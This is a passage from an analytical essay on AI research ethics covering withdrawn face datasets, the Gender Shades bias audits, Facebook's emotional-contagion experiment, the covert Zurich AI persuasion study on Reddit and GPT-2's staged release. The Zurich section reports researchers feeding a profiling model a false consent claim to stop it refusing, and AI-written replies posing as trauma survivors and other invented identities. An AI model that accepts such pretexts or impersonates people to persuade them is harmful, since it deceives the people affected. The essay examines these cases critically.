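The withdrawals followed an investigation by Adam Harvey, an independent researcher, and reporting by the *Financial Times*. Adam Harvey Studio's *Origins and Endpoints* describes how he traced the sources and users of such images. His page on the *Duke Multi-Target Multi-Camera Tracking Dataset* explains that the cameras filmed students walking to and from class. The Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students’ faces* (2019) reported that private companies and military academies in China had used the footage to test their systems.

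One of the Duke researchers apologised in the same student newspaper for breaking the institutional review board's guidelines by filming outdoors instead of indoors and releasing the footage without protections. Following the guidelines would have prevented much of the harm. Review boards seldom scrutinise pictures from the web even that much, since they often exempt data that are already public.

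Microsoft had intended its set to contain only celebrities. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) notes that it also included other people who had to maintain an online presence. Microsoft gave the *Financial Times* a different reason for the removal, that "the research challenge is over". Microsoft also said, in a statement quoted by the trade site Biometric Update, that the employee who ran the website had left. Stanford said that one of its researchers had asked for Brainwash to be removed.

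Neither company laboratories nor universities did well here. The builders of all four sets knew where the pictures came from, so they already knew that the subjects had not agreed. Harvey treated this as a harm and found out who was using the data.

### Use after withdrawal

Withdrawing the images did little to stop people using them. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) examined 946 papers that cited the Duke, Microsoft or Massachusetts sets or versions derived from them. Papers in the sample published in 2020 used the Duke data 73 times and the Microsoft data 54 times. The sample covered a fifth of the relevant papers, which suggests about 365 and 270 uses that year. Some of that research may have begun before the withdrawals in April 2019.

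Only one of the 73 Duke uses and 11 of the 54 Microsoft uses involved the original set. The others involved edited versions or models already trained on the images. For example, *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020) describes how a group at Imperial College London offered a cleaned version of Microsoft's set to competitors at a 2019 workshop. Microsoft's licence had prohibited redistribution and allowed only non-commercial research. Peng and colleagues found 21 code repositories offering models trained on the images, and only three kept the non-commercial restriction.

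Use of Microsoft's dataset may have fallen since. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four projects using it on the code-sharing site GitHub in December 2022, and compared this with the earlier figure of 21. But the two teams searched differently, and the earlier team counted repositories of trained models. Neither count includes companies' private use.

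Peng and colleagues partly blame the way the creators withdrew the data. Duke and Microsoft took down the datasets' websites without asking people to stop using the images. By contrast, the MIT researchers who built Tiny Images, the set of 80 million small pictures that came up in the NeurIPS ethics reviews, asked people to stop using it and delete their copies.

### The Gender Shades audit

Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, noticed that some face software could not detect her dark-skinned face. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) then tested whether three commercial gender classifiers, which label a single face as male or female, made more mistakes on some groups than on others. Face recognition is a different task, in which software compares two images to decide whether they show the same person.

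Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru first checked two existing test sets and found that lighter-skinned people made up about 80% of one, a government set called IJB-A, and 86% of the other. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of IJB-A. So they built their own set from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. These parliaments have many women, and the countries' populations lie toward opposite ends of the range of skin color.

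A dermatologist assigned each face to one of six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. Buolamwini and Gebru called the first three types lighter and the last three darker. In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++. The table gives the percentage of each group that the software mislabeled.

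| Product | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

The last column hides most of the problem. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the faces, so they account for 0.213 × 34.7 = 7.4 of the 12.1 percentage points in IBM's overall error, or 61% of its mistakes. The overall figure also depends heavily on who is in the test. IJB-A was 4.4% darker women, 16.0% darker men, 20.2% lighter women and 59.4% lighter men. If IBM's error rate for each group stayed the same, its overall error on that mix would be:

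0.044 × 34.7 + 0.160 × 12.0 + 0.202 × 7.1 + 0.594 × 0.3 ≈ 5.1%

A company that tested its product on such a set and looked only at the average would think the product was more than twice as accurate as it was on the parliamentary portraits.

Buolamwini and Gebru found the same pattern when they looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were of good quality and the subjects had a wide range of skin types. They checked this because the European portraits were generally sharper than the African ones, so poor photographs could have explained the gap. In the South African portraits, all of Microsoft's errors were on darker-skinned women, 23.8% of whom it mislabeled. The audit could not establish the cause, because darker skin may go together with facial features or hairstyles that were rare in the companies' training data.

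Gebru was working at Microsoft Research when the paper appeared, so she helped to publish a serious fault in her own employer's product. But the audit did not require inside access or usage data. Any developer could have sent the same portraits to the same products.

### What earlier tests had shown

Researchers already knew that face software worked better for some people than for others. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement agency, reported differences in accuracy by sex and age in 2003. In 2011 researchers found that recognition systems from Western and East Asian countries tended to be more accurate on faces from their own region. A 2012 study found that systems used by American police were less accurate for women, Black people and people aged 18 to 30. In 2016 researchers at Georgetown University called for tests of whether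 accuracy varied by race, because police were already using the technology widely.

There was less evidence on gender classification. In 2015, NIST found that programs did 1.8 to 12.5 percentage points worse on women's faces than on men's. It used country of origin as a proxy for ethnicity, but none of its ten locations was in Africa or the Caribbean. Another study had reported that ethnicity made no difference, but it had divided faces only into Caucasian and non-Caucasian.

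Others had already foreseen and measured unequal errors, but Buolamwini and Gebru were the first to measure them by skin type and sex together. They also named the products, which gave customers and reporters something to ask the companies about.

### The follow-up audit and Amazon's objections

The companies received the paper in December 2017, two months before the public did. IBM released a new version of its product 66 days later, and Microsoft and Megvii did so after about six months. When Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019), error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen to about 1.5% at Microsoft, 4% at Megvii and 17% at IBM. This follow-up also had a link to a company, since Deborah Raji, an engineering student in Toronto, was a mentee at Google AI, according to *Study takes aim at biased AI facial-recognition technology* (2019).

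The follow-up added two companies. Amazon's product mislabeled 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and the product from Kairos, a small American firm, mislabeled 22.5%. Neither made any mistakes on lighter-skinned men. The contrast with the first three companies suggests that publicity pushed them to improve, but it doesn't prove this, because nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos the year before, and they may have been improving too. The first three companies may also have improved more on this kind of portrait than on others.

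IBM's own test gave a much lower error rate for darker-skinned women, 3.46%, because it counted only answers in which the software was at least 99% confident. To help reduce unequal errors, the company also released a set of a million faces meant to represent people more fairly. It took the pictures from Flickr without asking the people in them, repeating an older problem with consent.

Amazon disputed the follow-up audit. Matt Wood, an Amazon manager, called the findings "false and misleading" (O'Brien, 2019, *Face recognition researcher fights Amazon over biased AI*). He objected that the audit had tested gender classification rather than face recognition, and had not used the product as Amazon intended. A group of AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, replied that bias in one task is a reason for concern about the other, especially when police use the product.

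Wood was right that gender classification and face recognition are different tasks, and the error rate for one cannot be used as the error rate for the other. But Amazon did not answer the finding about gender classification, a feature it also sold. The American Civil Liberties Union, a campaigning organisation, had tested Amazon's face recognition in 2018, and the product had falsely matched 28 members of Congress to other people.

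The argument about intended use was partly about the threshold, the score above which software reports a match. Raji and Fried write that Amazon retested its product at a higher threshold and claimed better results, while its police customers were using the lower default. Raji was a party to the dispute, but the point is sound, because a seller that recommends one setting and ships another should expect outsiders to test the one customers use.

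### The government's tests in 2019

NIST settled much of the argument in December 2019 by testing face recognition directly. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers, mostly companies, on 18.27 million government photographs of 8.49 million people. They agreed with Amazon that the MIT audits had not tested face recognition, but found that it also had large gaps in error rates between demographic groups.

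They separated two kinds of error. A false negative is a failure to match two pictures of the same person, and a false positive is a match between two different people. For a threshold *T*, the false match rate is:

FMR(*T*) = pairs of different people scoring *T* or more / all pairs of different people

Most operators use one threshold for everybody. Suppose that at this threshold the software wrongly matches one in 100,000 pairs of different people in one group and one in 1,000 in another. In a million such comparisons in each group, it would make about 10 false matches in the first and 1,000 in the second. Raising the threshold reduces both numbers but makes the software miss more true matches.

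False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. In good-quality photographs, false positives were most common among West African, East African and East Asian people and least common among Eastern Europeans. The false positive rate was two to five times as high for women as for men. Several algorithms developed in China did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that training data matter.

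The gap was not inevitable, since Grother and colleagues could detect no difference in false positives in a few developers' programs for searching large databases, including those from the Japanese company NEC. But these tests used official photographs and none from the internet or surveillance cameras, so they do not show how the programs perform on worse images.

They also do not show what happens when police use the software. An analyst at an Oregon sheriff's office told O'Brien that any bias in Amazon's software did not affect the outcome because a person made the final decision. Grother and colleagues agree that if software always returns the 50 closest faces, the outcome depends on the human reviewer's judgement, but they add that research has found people to be poor at this task.

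### What the sellers could have known

The dates best fit the view that companies selling gender classification had not looked properly for errors. For years, public studies had given them reason to test by sex and ethnicity, and none of the three companies in the first audit documented its product's accuracy on existing gender tests. Microsoft and Megvii removed most of the gap within about six months of receiving the results, so they were able to fix most of it. IBM is harder to judge because Grother and colleagues write that it was working on bias before the audit, and 66 days is short enough that a new version may already have been under way. Internal records could still show that someone at one of these companies had measured the gap without disclosing it.

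Sellers of face recognition had less excuse. NIST began giving developers results by demographic group in 2017, so participating companies saw, or could have seen, evidence of the gap at least two years before the large report. NIST was also publishing such results, so the companies were not keeping the gap secret, though their customers may never have read the reports. Grother and colleagues explain that developers entered the tests mainly to reduce false negatives overall. Those overall results sold the product, but they did not show who would suffer from false matches.

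External audits worked here because outsiders could buy access to the products and check the result for every face against a known answer. They would work less well for harms that appear only after months of use, or for systems that outsiders cannot query.

### Police sales and wrongful arrests

Companies changed their sales policies much later than their software. In June 2020, during protests over racism and policing in the United States, IBM left the face recognition market, Amazon suspended police use of its product for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until Congress regulated the technology. IBM and Microsoft had received the first audit two and a half years earlier. The audits gave critics evidence, but the timing suggests that the protests did more to cause these changes.

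Amazon extended its suspension indefinitely in 2021, and Microsoft withdrew its gender classification feature in 2022. IBM returned to the field in 2023 with a British government contract for a system that includes face matching. Other suppliers had sold to the authorities throughout. In January 2026 the Department of Homeland Security named NEC as the supplier of an app that American immigration officers use to identify people from phone pictures, whereas NEC's strong results in 2019 were on official photographs.

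In January 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that police had wrongly arrested at least eight Americans after a face recognition match. The true number is probably higher, because police do not always disclose that they used the software. A person made the final decision in each case, so human review is not the safeguard that the Oregon analyst described. Detroit's police, who made several of these arrests, agreed in 2024 not to arrest anyone based on a match alone.

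The error gap also persists in some systems. In December 2025 the British government published tests of software that police use to search their national database. At one setting, the software returned a false match in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, including 9.9% for Black women. Police leaders had learned of the gap more than a year earlier and raised the threshold for a match, which narrowed the gap, but reversed the change after local forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

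## Experiments on people at Facebook in 2014 and the University of Zurich in 2025

In two experiments on social media, researchers changed what people read to see how they would react, without asking their permission. The people in the face datasets weren't asked for permission either, but nobody tried to influence them. Facebook ran the first experiment in 2012 and published it in 2014 with co-authors from Cornell University. Researchers linked to the University of Zurich ran the second on the discussion site Reddit and disclosed it in 2025. A university ethics committee had some contact with each project, so the two experiments are a good test of ethics review, the main formal procedure universities have for foreseeing harm to the people they study.

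### Facebook's test of emotional contagion

Emotional contagion is the spread of feelings from one person to another. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports an experiment on whether it happens when people merely read each other's posts. Adam Kramer worked at Facebook, Jeffrey Hancock taught at Cornell, and Jamie Guillory was Hancock's graduate student.

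For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed which of their friends' posts 689,003 people saw in their news feeds. One group saw fewer positive posts and another saw fewer negative ones. Software counted a post as positive if it contained at least one word from a list of positive words, and identified negative posts the same way with a list of negative words. Each time someone in the first group loaded the feed, every positive post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user's ID number. The missing posts still appeared on the friends' own pages.

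Removing posts also shortens the feed, so each group needed its own comparison group. Positive words appeared in 46.8% of posts and negative words in 22.4%. If a user lost 10% of positive posts, the matching comparison user lost 10% of 46.8%, or 4.68%, of all posts at random. For negative posts, the figure was 2.24%. The table gives the change in the percentage of emotional words that people then wrote and the effect size *d*, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation.

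| Posts removed | Positive words written | Negative words written |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.10 points (*d* = 0.02) | +0.04 points (*d* = 0.001) |
| Negative | +0.06 points (*d* = 0.008) | −0.07 points (*d* = 0.02) |

These effects are tiny. A *d* of 0.02 would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 49th percentile. A change of 0.1 percentage points is one positive word in every 1,000, and participants wrote fewer than 200 words each that week, so Facebook's intervention removed about one positive word for every five or six people. Participants' moods also may not have changed, since someone who sees fewer cheerful posts may write fewer without feeling worse.

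However, a small average effect is limited reassurance, because it does not show how the week affected people who were grieving or severely depressed. A random sample of that size must have included such people, since the only stated requirement for taking part was viewing Facebook in English.

### Why Cornell did not review it

Kramer and colleagues wrote that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data use policy when they opened their accounts. This is a very weak form of consent, because people cannot learn from a general policy that a particular experiment exists, what it will do to them or how to leave it.

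Cornell's institutional review board decided that the project fell outside the university's program for protecting human subjects, because Facebook had conducted the experiment for internal purposes. Yet the paper credits all three authors with designing the research, although only Kramer ran the experiment and analysed the data. Cornell researchers could therefore help plan an experiment on hundreds of thousands of people without a review by Cornell, as long as the company ran it and handled the data.

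Facebook did not need a review either. The Common Rule, the US federal rule on human subjects, mainly covers research that federal agencies conduct or pay for, so companies that fund their own experiments are mostly outside it. The journal, *PNAS*, expected its authors to follow the rule anyway. After critics questioned the lack of consent, editor-in-chief Inder Verma defended the decision to publish, given the information the editors had, in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*. But he called it a matter of concern that Facebook's practices may not have been "fully consistent" with the principles of obtaining consent and letting people opt out. Facebook later admitted that it had gone about the study the wrong way, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*.

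Facebook has a reasonable defence, though it doesn't make the published experiment acceptable. The company has to choose which posts to show and continually tests new ways of choosing, and Kramer and colleagues presented their experiment as one of those tests. If Facebook had kept the result to itself, there would have been no paper to criticise. A firm that learned only that publishing invites criticism would go on testing and stop publishing, which would deprive the public of some knowledge without protecting any users. That is a reason to review unpublished tests as well.

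### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

On ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with nearly four million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award it a "delta". The forum bans undisclosed AI. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers posed as ordinary members and posted AI-written replies. They described the work in an anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025).

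Software first excluded posts that required recent knowledge, then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three methods. In the generic method, language models saw only the post. In the personalised method, another model first read the user's last 100 posts and comments and guessed the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The third method used a model trained on past comments that had won deltas. For each post, the system wrote 16 replies, a model judged them in a knockout tournament, and an account posted the winner after a delay, typically of about 15 minutes.

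| Source of reply | Replies that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| AI, trained on the forum's winning comments | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human members | 2.7% | 2–3% |

Profiling people was the most intrusive part of the experiment, and it produced no clear benefit. The personalised replies did only 1.2 percentage points better than the generic ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

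The comparison with humans has a serious weakness. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but discarded those whose authors later deleted them, which left 478. If authors who had not changed their minds were more likely to delete their posts, the AI's success rates are too high. The Decoder reported 1,783 AI comments and 137 deltas, or about eight deltas per 100 comments. This rate is not directly comparable with the draft's figures, because the AI may have commented several times in one discussion, but it is another reason for caution. A delta is also a public gesture in a debating forum, and the experiment did not establish whether anyone still held the new opinion a week later.

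### What the committee advised and what the researchers did

A researcher then employed at Zurich had submitted the plan to the ethics committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences in April 2024. It was part of a larger project on whether AI could reduce polarisation in political debate (Ho, 2025). Only this one of the project's four studies used bots.

The university's ethics committee anticipated problems with the study. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, it considered the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. But its advice was not binding. The researchers told nobody on the forum until the experiment was over, and they knowingly broke the rule against undisclosed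 AI. They argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules.

According to the forum's moderators, the CMV Mod Team (2025), in *META*, the committee had authorised arguments based on people's values, but the Zurich researchers also switched to personalised arguments without consulting it again. The researchers had mentioned a provision that let them submit a group of studies before working out the details of each. If the moderators' account is right, the committee never assessed the profiling used to personalise the arguments.

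The researchers falsely told the profiling model that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", and instructed it not to worry about ethics or privacy. They presumably included the false claim to keep the model from refusing, so it is hard to believe that they had simply overlooked privacy.

The AI's invented identities, which included a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, caused particular anger. The Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst said in a Horizons interview, *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), that such identities would probably have disqualified the study from the low-risk category. She added that, as a committee member, she might not have predicted them.

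That is fair to the committee but not to the researchers, who said they had checked every comment for harm before posting it. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments in *How Far Did They Go?* after Reddit allowed their release. Using a language model to label them, they found that 657 (42.9%) claimed a personal identity or experience. Some of these claims were mundane, such as working in technology, but anyone reading all the comments would have noticed the pattern long before the four months were up. A second review after the first hundred comments could have caught a problem that was hard to see in the proposal.

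### How the university and Reddit responded

On 17 March 2025, the researchers told the moderators about the experiment. The moderators complained to the university, then told the forum on 26 April. By then the university had formally warned the principal investigator. It said it could not forbid publication, and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate because the risks, such as trauma, were "minimal".

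Other researchers disagreed strongly. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell asked whether the forum could still serve its purpose if members suspected they were arguing with bots. The university's assessment seems to have left out this kind of harm. The forum of four million members lost some of the trust it depends on, even if each person who received an AI reply lost very little.

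Reddit banned the accounts and announced "formal legal demands" against the university and the researchers. Its chief lawyer, Ben Lee, called the work "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit also had a commercial interest, because it lets OpenAI train models on its users' conversations under an agreement, and conversations written by bots are worth less. The researchers apologised and decided not to publish. The ethics committee promised stricter reviews and said it would coordinate with online communities before future experiments.

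It remained unclear who was responsible for the Zurich experiment. A university committee had reviewed it, but the university told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment began, and that none of its researchers or students had worked on the project while it ran. The draft nevertheless cited the university's approval, and the researchers quoted the approval number to the moderators. Zurich's data protection commissioner did not know whether to investigate the university or the individuals. The earlier Facebook experiment had also involved university researchers, from Cornell, but it officially belonged to the company.

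### Whether the researchers could have asked

Ethics committees sometimes allow research without consent. Hurst said she would first check whether the risk was no greater than in daily life, whether another method could answer the question, and whether the knowledge was valuable enough to justify proceeding without consent. Participants should learn the truth as soon as possible and be able to withdraw their data. Just as researchers ask a school before studying it, she would also have required permission from the moderators, who say they would have refused.

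OpenAI had tested how persuasive its models were without experimenting on ChangeMyView's members, using a downloaded copy of their discussions instead. In this case the company laboratory chose the more considerate design, although its method could not show whether the models' arguments would have changed the original posters' minds.

Later studies came closer to real persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with champion debaters and professional canvassers, using 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people, all of whom gave informed consent. The research team came from universities and the British government's AI Security Institute. In one experiment, participants could give real money to a charity, and the AI was nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising it. People who know they are in a study may behave differently,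 but this experiment measured actual donations.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) assigned 3,160 participants to different chatbots, one of which quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after a single openly persuasive conversation. This doesn't refute the Zurich result, because members of ChangeMyView ask for counterarguments and know that someone is trying to persuade them. The Zurich team hid that the arguments came from AI, whereas Kalla's participants knew they were talking to a machine but were not told that it would argue against their view.

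Oda, Makovi and colleagues began another covert experiment on Reddit in April 2025, the month the Zurich scandal broke, with ethics approval from the London School of Economics (*A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, 2026). They used accounts that looked either human or like bots to give small awards to more than 2,100 users, and studied what the users posted afterwards. They avoided forums on politics and mental health, and screened out posts on sensitive subjects. Like the Zurich team, they deceived users and did not obtain informed consent, which they acknowledged. They decided against collecting more data because the awards did not seem to benefit anyone. The experiment suggests that an ethics committee and careful researchers can greatly reduce the risk of a covert study, though users still had no say in whether to take part.

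### What review boards miss

Both experiments lacked participants' consent, a problem that ethics committees exist to examine. Cornell's board judged that it had no jurisdiction over the Facebook study, and Zurich's committee gave sound advice that it could not enforce. An American board with jurisdiction over the Zurich study could have refused approval or halted the work.

Such a board would still have had to ignore the long-range effects of a study's findings, because the federal rule excludes them. In the Zurich case, a board could have asked whether an insulting reply might upset a member, but not whether the published method might help propagandists run bots that nobody notices. The researchers themselves warned of covert botnets in their draft and urged platforms to develop ways to detect them.

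The restriction is partly sensible. A board that could reject research because of how people might one day use the results could block unwelcome findings, and its members may be no better than anyone else at predicting the future. But the restriction leaves most AI research without any ethics review, because projects without human subjects never reach a board, however dangerous their results might be.

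Boards also consider individuals more readily than communities. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes a paper by Minna Lyons of Liverpool John Moores University and colleagues, who said they had ethical approval. They retracted it after complaints, and Lyons apologised for the distress it had caused the community. Jaidka and Ahmed recommend that researchers consult communities in advance, disclose AI-written text and never impersonate people in debate forums.

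### Reviews tied to funding and reviews inside companies

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review, developed by an interdisciplinary group of researchers in 2020, examines the risks to society that review boards have to ignore. As Deng, Barocas and Vaughan explain, researchers must consider these risks, and ways to reduce them, before they can receive grant money. Because an application for funds triggers the review, it can cover projects without human subjects. Unlike a conference impact statement, it also takes place while researchers can still change their plans.

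This review has more power than the Zurich committee had because it controls money, but only over people who need that money. Facebook paid for its own experiment and could have ignored such a process. The Zurich researchers changed their design after the ethics committee's review, and they might have done the same after receiving funds. In 2023, a task force requested by Congress proposed a related approach, in which the government would consider effects on society when researchers apply to use a planned public resource for AI research. That would cover academics who need computing power, but not the large companies that own it.

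A company that funds its own experiment can design the internal review as it likes. The Common Rule does not require it to include an outsider among the reviewers, let them stop the work or publish their decisions. Company reviewers could in principle do better than a university board, because they can see product plans and usage data and keep watching the product after launch. But they work for the firm that wants the result, and outsiders can seldom check whether they objected.

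University committees are not very open either. The public learned why Cornell had not reviewed the Facebook study only after the researchers explained this to the journal, and learned what the Zurich committee had advised only after the scandal. But the Zurich researchers told the forum's moderators about their experiment as part of a disclosure step in the approved plan. The members therefore found out because of the approval, although it had failed to protect them. A company that experiments on its own users and never publishes the results has no such disclosure step.

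## Language models from 2019 to 2021

In February 2019 OpenAI withheld most of GPT-2, a language model, saying that other people could misuse it and cause harm. A language model learns to predict the next word in a text, and writes by making one prediction after another. In late 2020 Google told employees to withdraw a paper about the dangers of language models, or at least to take their names off it.

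OpenAI was still a non-profit with nothing to sell, so it lost no sales by withholding GPT-2. It was not yet a company laboratory in the full sense, though it set up a profit-making arm in March 2019 and took $1 billion from Microsoft that July.

### GPT-2's staged release

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it learned from eight million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and approved of. About half of its attempts to write about familiar subjects such as Brexit were reasonable, but the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

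OpenAI's researchers feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, fill social media with fake or abusive posts, and automate spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords). They released only a much smaller model and withheld the full one, the training code and the data, hoping to gain time for a public discussion. They admitted that they were not sure this was right and that other groups could reproduce their work.

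In May OpenAI began what it called a staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time and studying each before the next.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | not given |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% | 6.91 |

The scores come from a survey by researchers at Cornell, one of four outside partners that studied the models. In earlier work by Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked the better samples, as a propagandist would, so the 72% measures what GPT-2 could do with human help.

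OpenAI said in November that the small gain in credibility over the August model made it more willing to release the full one. But if each model is only slightly more convincing than the last, a developer can use this reasoning to justify every release without asking whether the total increase is acceptable.

The Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and found that they could produce propaganda for each cause. The University of Oregon tested for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how well software could detect GPT-2's writing. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but that level of accuracy could still mean that most flagged posts were written by people. For example, if GPT-2 wrote one in every 100 posts on a website, a detector that was right 95%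 of the time about both human and machine writing would flag 95 of the 100 machine-written posts in every 10,000. It would also flag 495 human-written ones, so about five in six flags would be wrong. OpenAI thought that a detector in real use would need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

The misuse studies were joint work. OpenAI had identified the danger and controlled access to the model, while universities did much of the measuring.

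### Copies and criticism

Withholding GPT-2 did not stop others from building similar models. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated it, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters. But none had published a full-size copy. Hugging Face, a company that distributes language software, decided not to release one. The University of Washington and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI at first withheld the larger versions of Grover, their model for writing and detecting fake news. Later in August two Brown University graduates published a full-size replica of GPT-2.

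Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage, who both worked on GPT-2's release, argued in 2019 that AI developers could cooperate on safety instead of racing. The other groups' restraint gives their argument some support, but the restraint lasted only about six months, and nobody was yet making much money from such models.

Outside researchers disagreed about OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), which appeared the day after the announcement, made a case for releasing the model, without claiming to settle the question. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* supported OpenAI, arguing that fake material was easier to make than ever and that people relied more heavily on social media for the truth than they ever had. In MIT Technology Review in August 2019, Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute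 questioned the fanfare around the model, while Jack Clark of OpenAI defended the precedent the company had set.

Secrecy made OpenAI's claims hard to check. A professor who doubted that GPT-2 was dangerous, or wanted to build a defence against it, needed either an invitation from OpenAI or enough computing power to make a copy. OpenAI also undercut its own caution by advertising the ability it feared and publishing a paper that described the method.

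### A false alarm or an early one

By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, only some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing. No wave of machine-written propaganda followed even after anyone could download the full model that month, so the warning did not seem false merely because people had heeded it. Some misuse may have gone unnoticed, because developers receive no usage data from models that people run on their own computers. Still, GPT-2 was probably too erratic to be useful to propagandists. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as models grew more reliable and coherent.

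The feared misuses appeared with later models. Websites full of machine-written news became common after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. In the Zurich experiment, AI replies passed as those of ordinary Reddit members for four months. Strauss and colleagues note that by 2025 Anthropic had documented people using its Claude models for recruitment fraud and to run networks of political bots on social media.

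OpenAI's warning about misuse was wrong about GPT-2 but came true for later language models. OpenAI correctly predicted the kinds of misuse but did not say when they would occur or estimate how much harm to expect, so its forecast offered little help in deciding when to withhold a model. It also missed the risk that GPT-2 could repeat personal details from its training data, which other researchers later demonstrated.

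### Google and the "Stochastic Parrots" paper

Timnit Gebru, co-author of the Gender Shades audit, had moved from Microsoft to Google, where she and Margaret Mitchell led the Ethical AI team. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) describes how the team worked inside the company to help prevent harm. When Gmail's suggested replies assumed that an engineer was a man, a team member spoke to someone working on the feature, and Google removed gendered pronouns from it. The team also helped persuade Google to limit its face recognition service to identifying public figures for media customers, although competitors sold theirs far more freely.

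In September 2020 Gebru and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, began a paper surveying the risks of large language models with a graduate student and several of Gebru's colleagues. Google was already using one such model, BERT, in its search engine. Gebru told Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, about the paper in October, and he replied that he would learn from reading it. In late November Megan Kacholia, a Google executive, gave Gebru about a week to withdraw the paper or remove the Google authors' names.

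Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* prints both sides' accounts. Dean wrote that the authors gave reviewers one day instead of the required two weeks and submitted the paper to a conference without waiting for comments. He said the reviewers then decided that it ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased. He added that Gebru had threatened to leave unless Google met her conditions, which included naming everyone consulted, and that Google had accepted her resignation.

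Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before she began writing it, and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment. Google gave her its objections in a confidential document that her manager could read to her but not hand over. According to Simonite, she offered to take her name off the paper if Google explained the review and set up a more open process, and said she would otherwise leave once she had prepared her team. Google rejected the offer on 2 December and ended her employment at once. Gebru called this a firing, while Google has maintained that she resigned.

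Lateness is a weak explanation for Google's response. Vice reported that Gebru submitted the paper for internal review on 7 October and received approval the next day. A group of Google employees published data showing that 41% of such approvals came after the deadline. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review, according to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020). The draft had 128 references and mentioned work on efficiency and bias, though it described that work as insufficient. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper.

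Google also objected to an email in which Gebru told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because they made no difference. That email may help explain why she lost her job so abruptly, but it can't explain the earlier order to withdraw the paper. Simonite could not establish who had decided to suppress the paper, or why. Some employees blamed the paper's closeness to search and advertising, and others blamed a rivalry with Google teams that had stronger ties to products.

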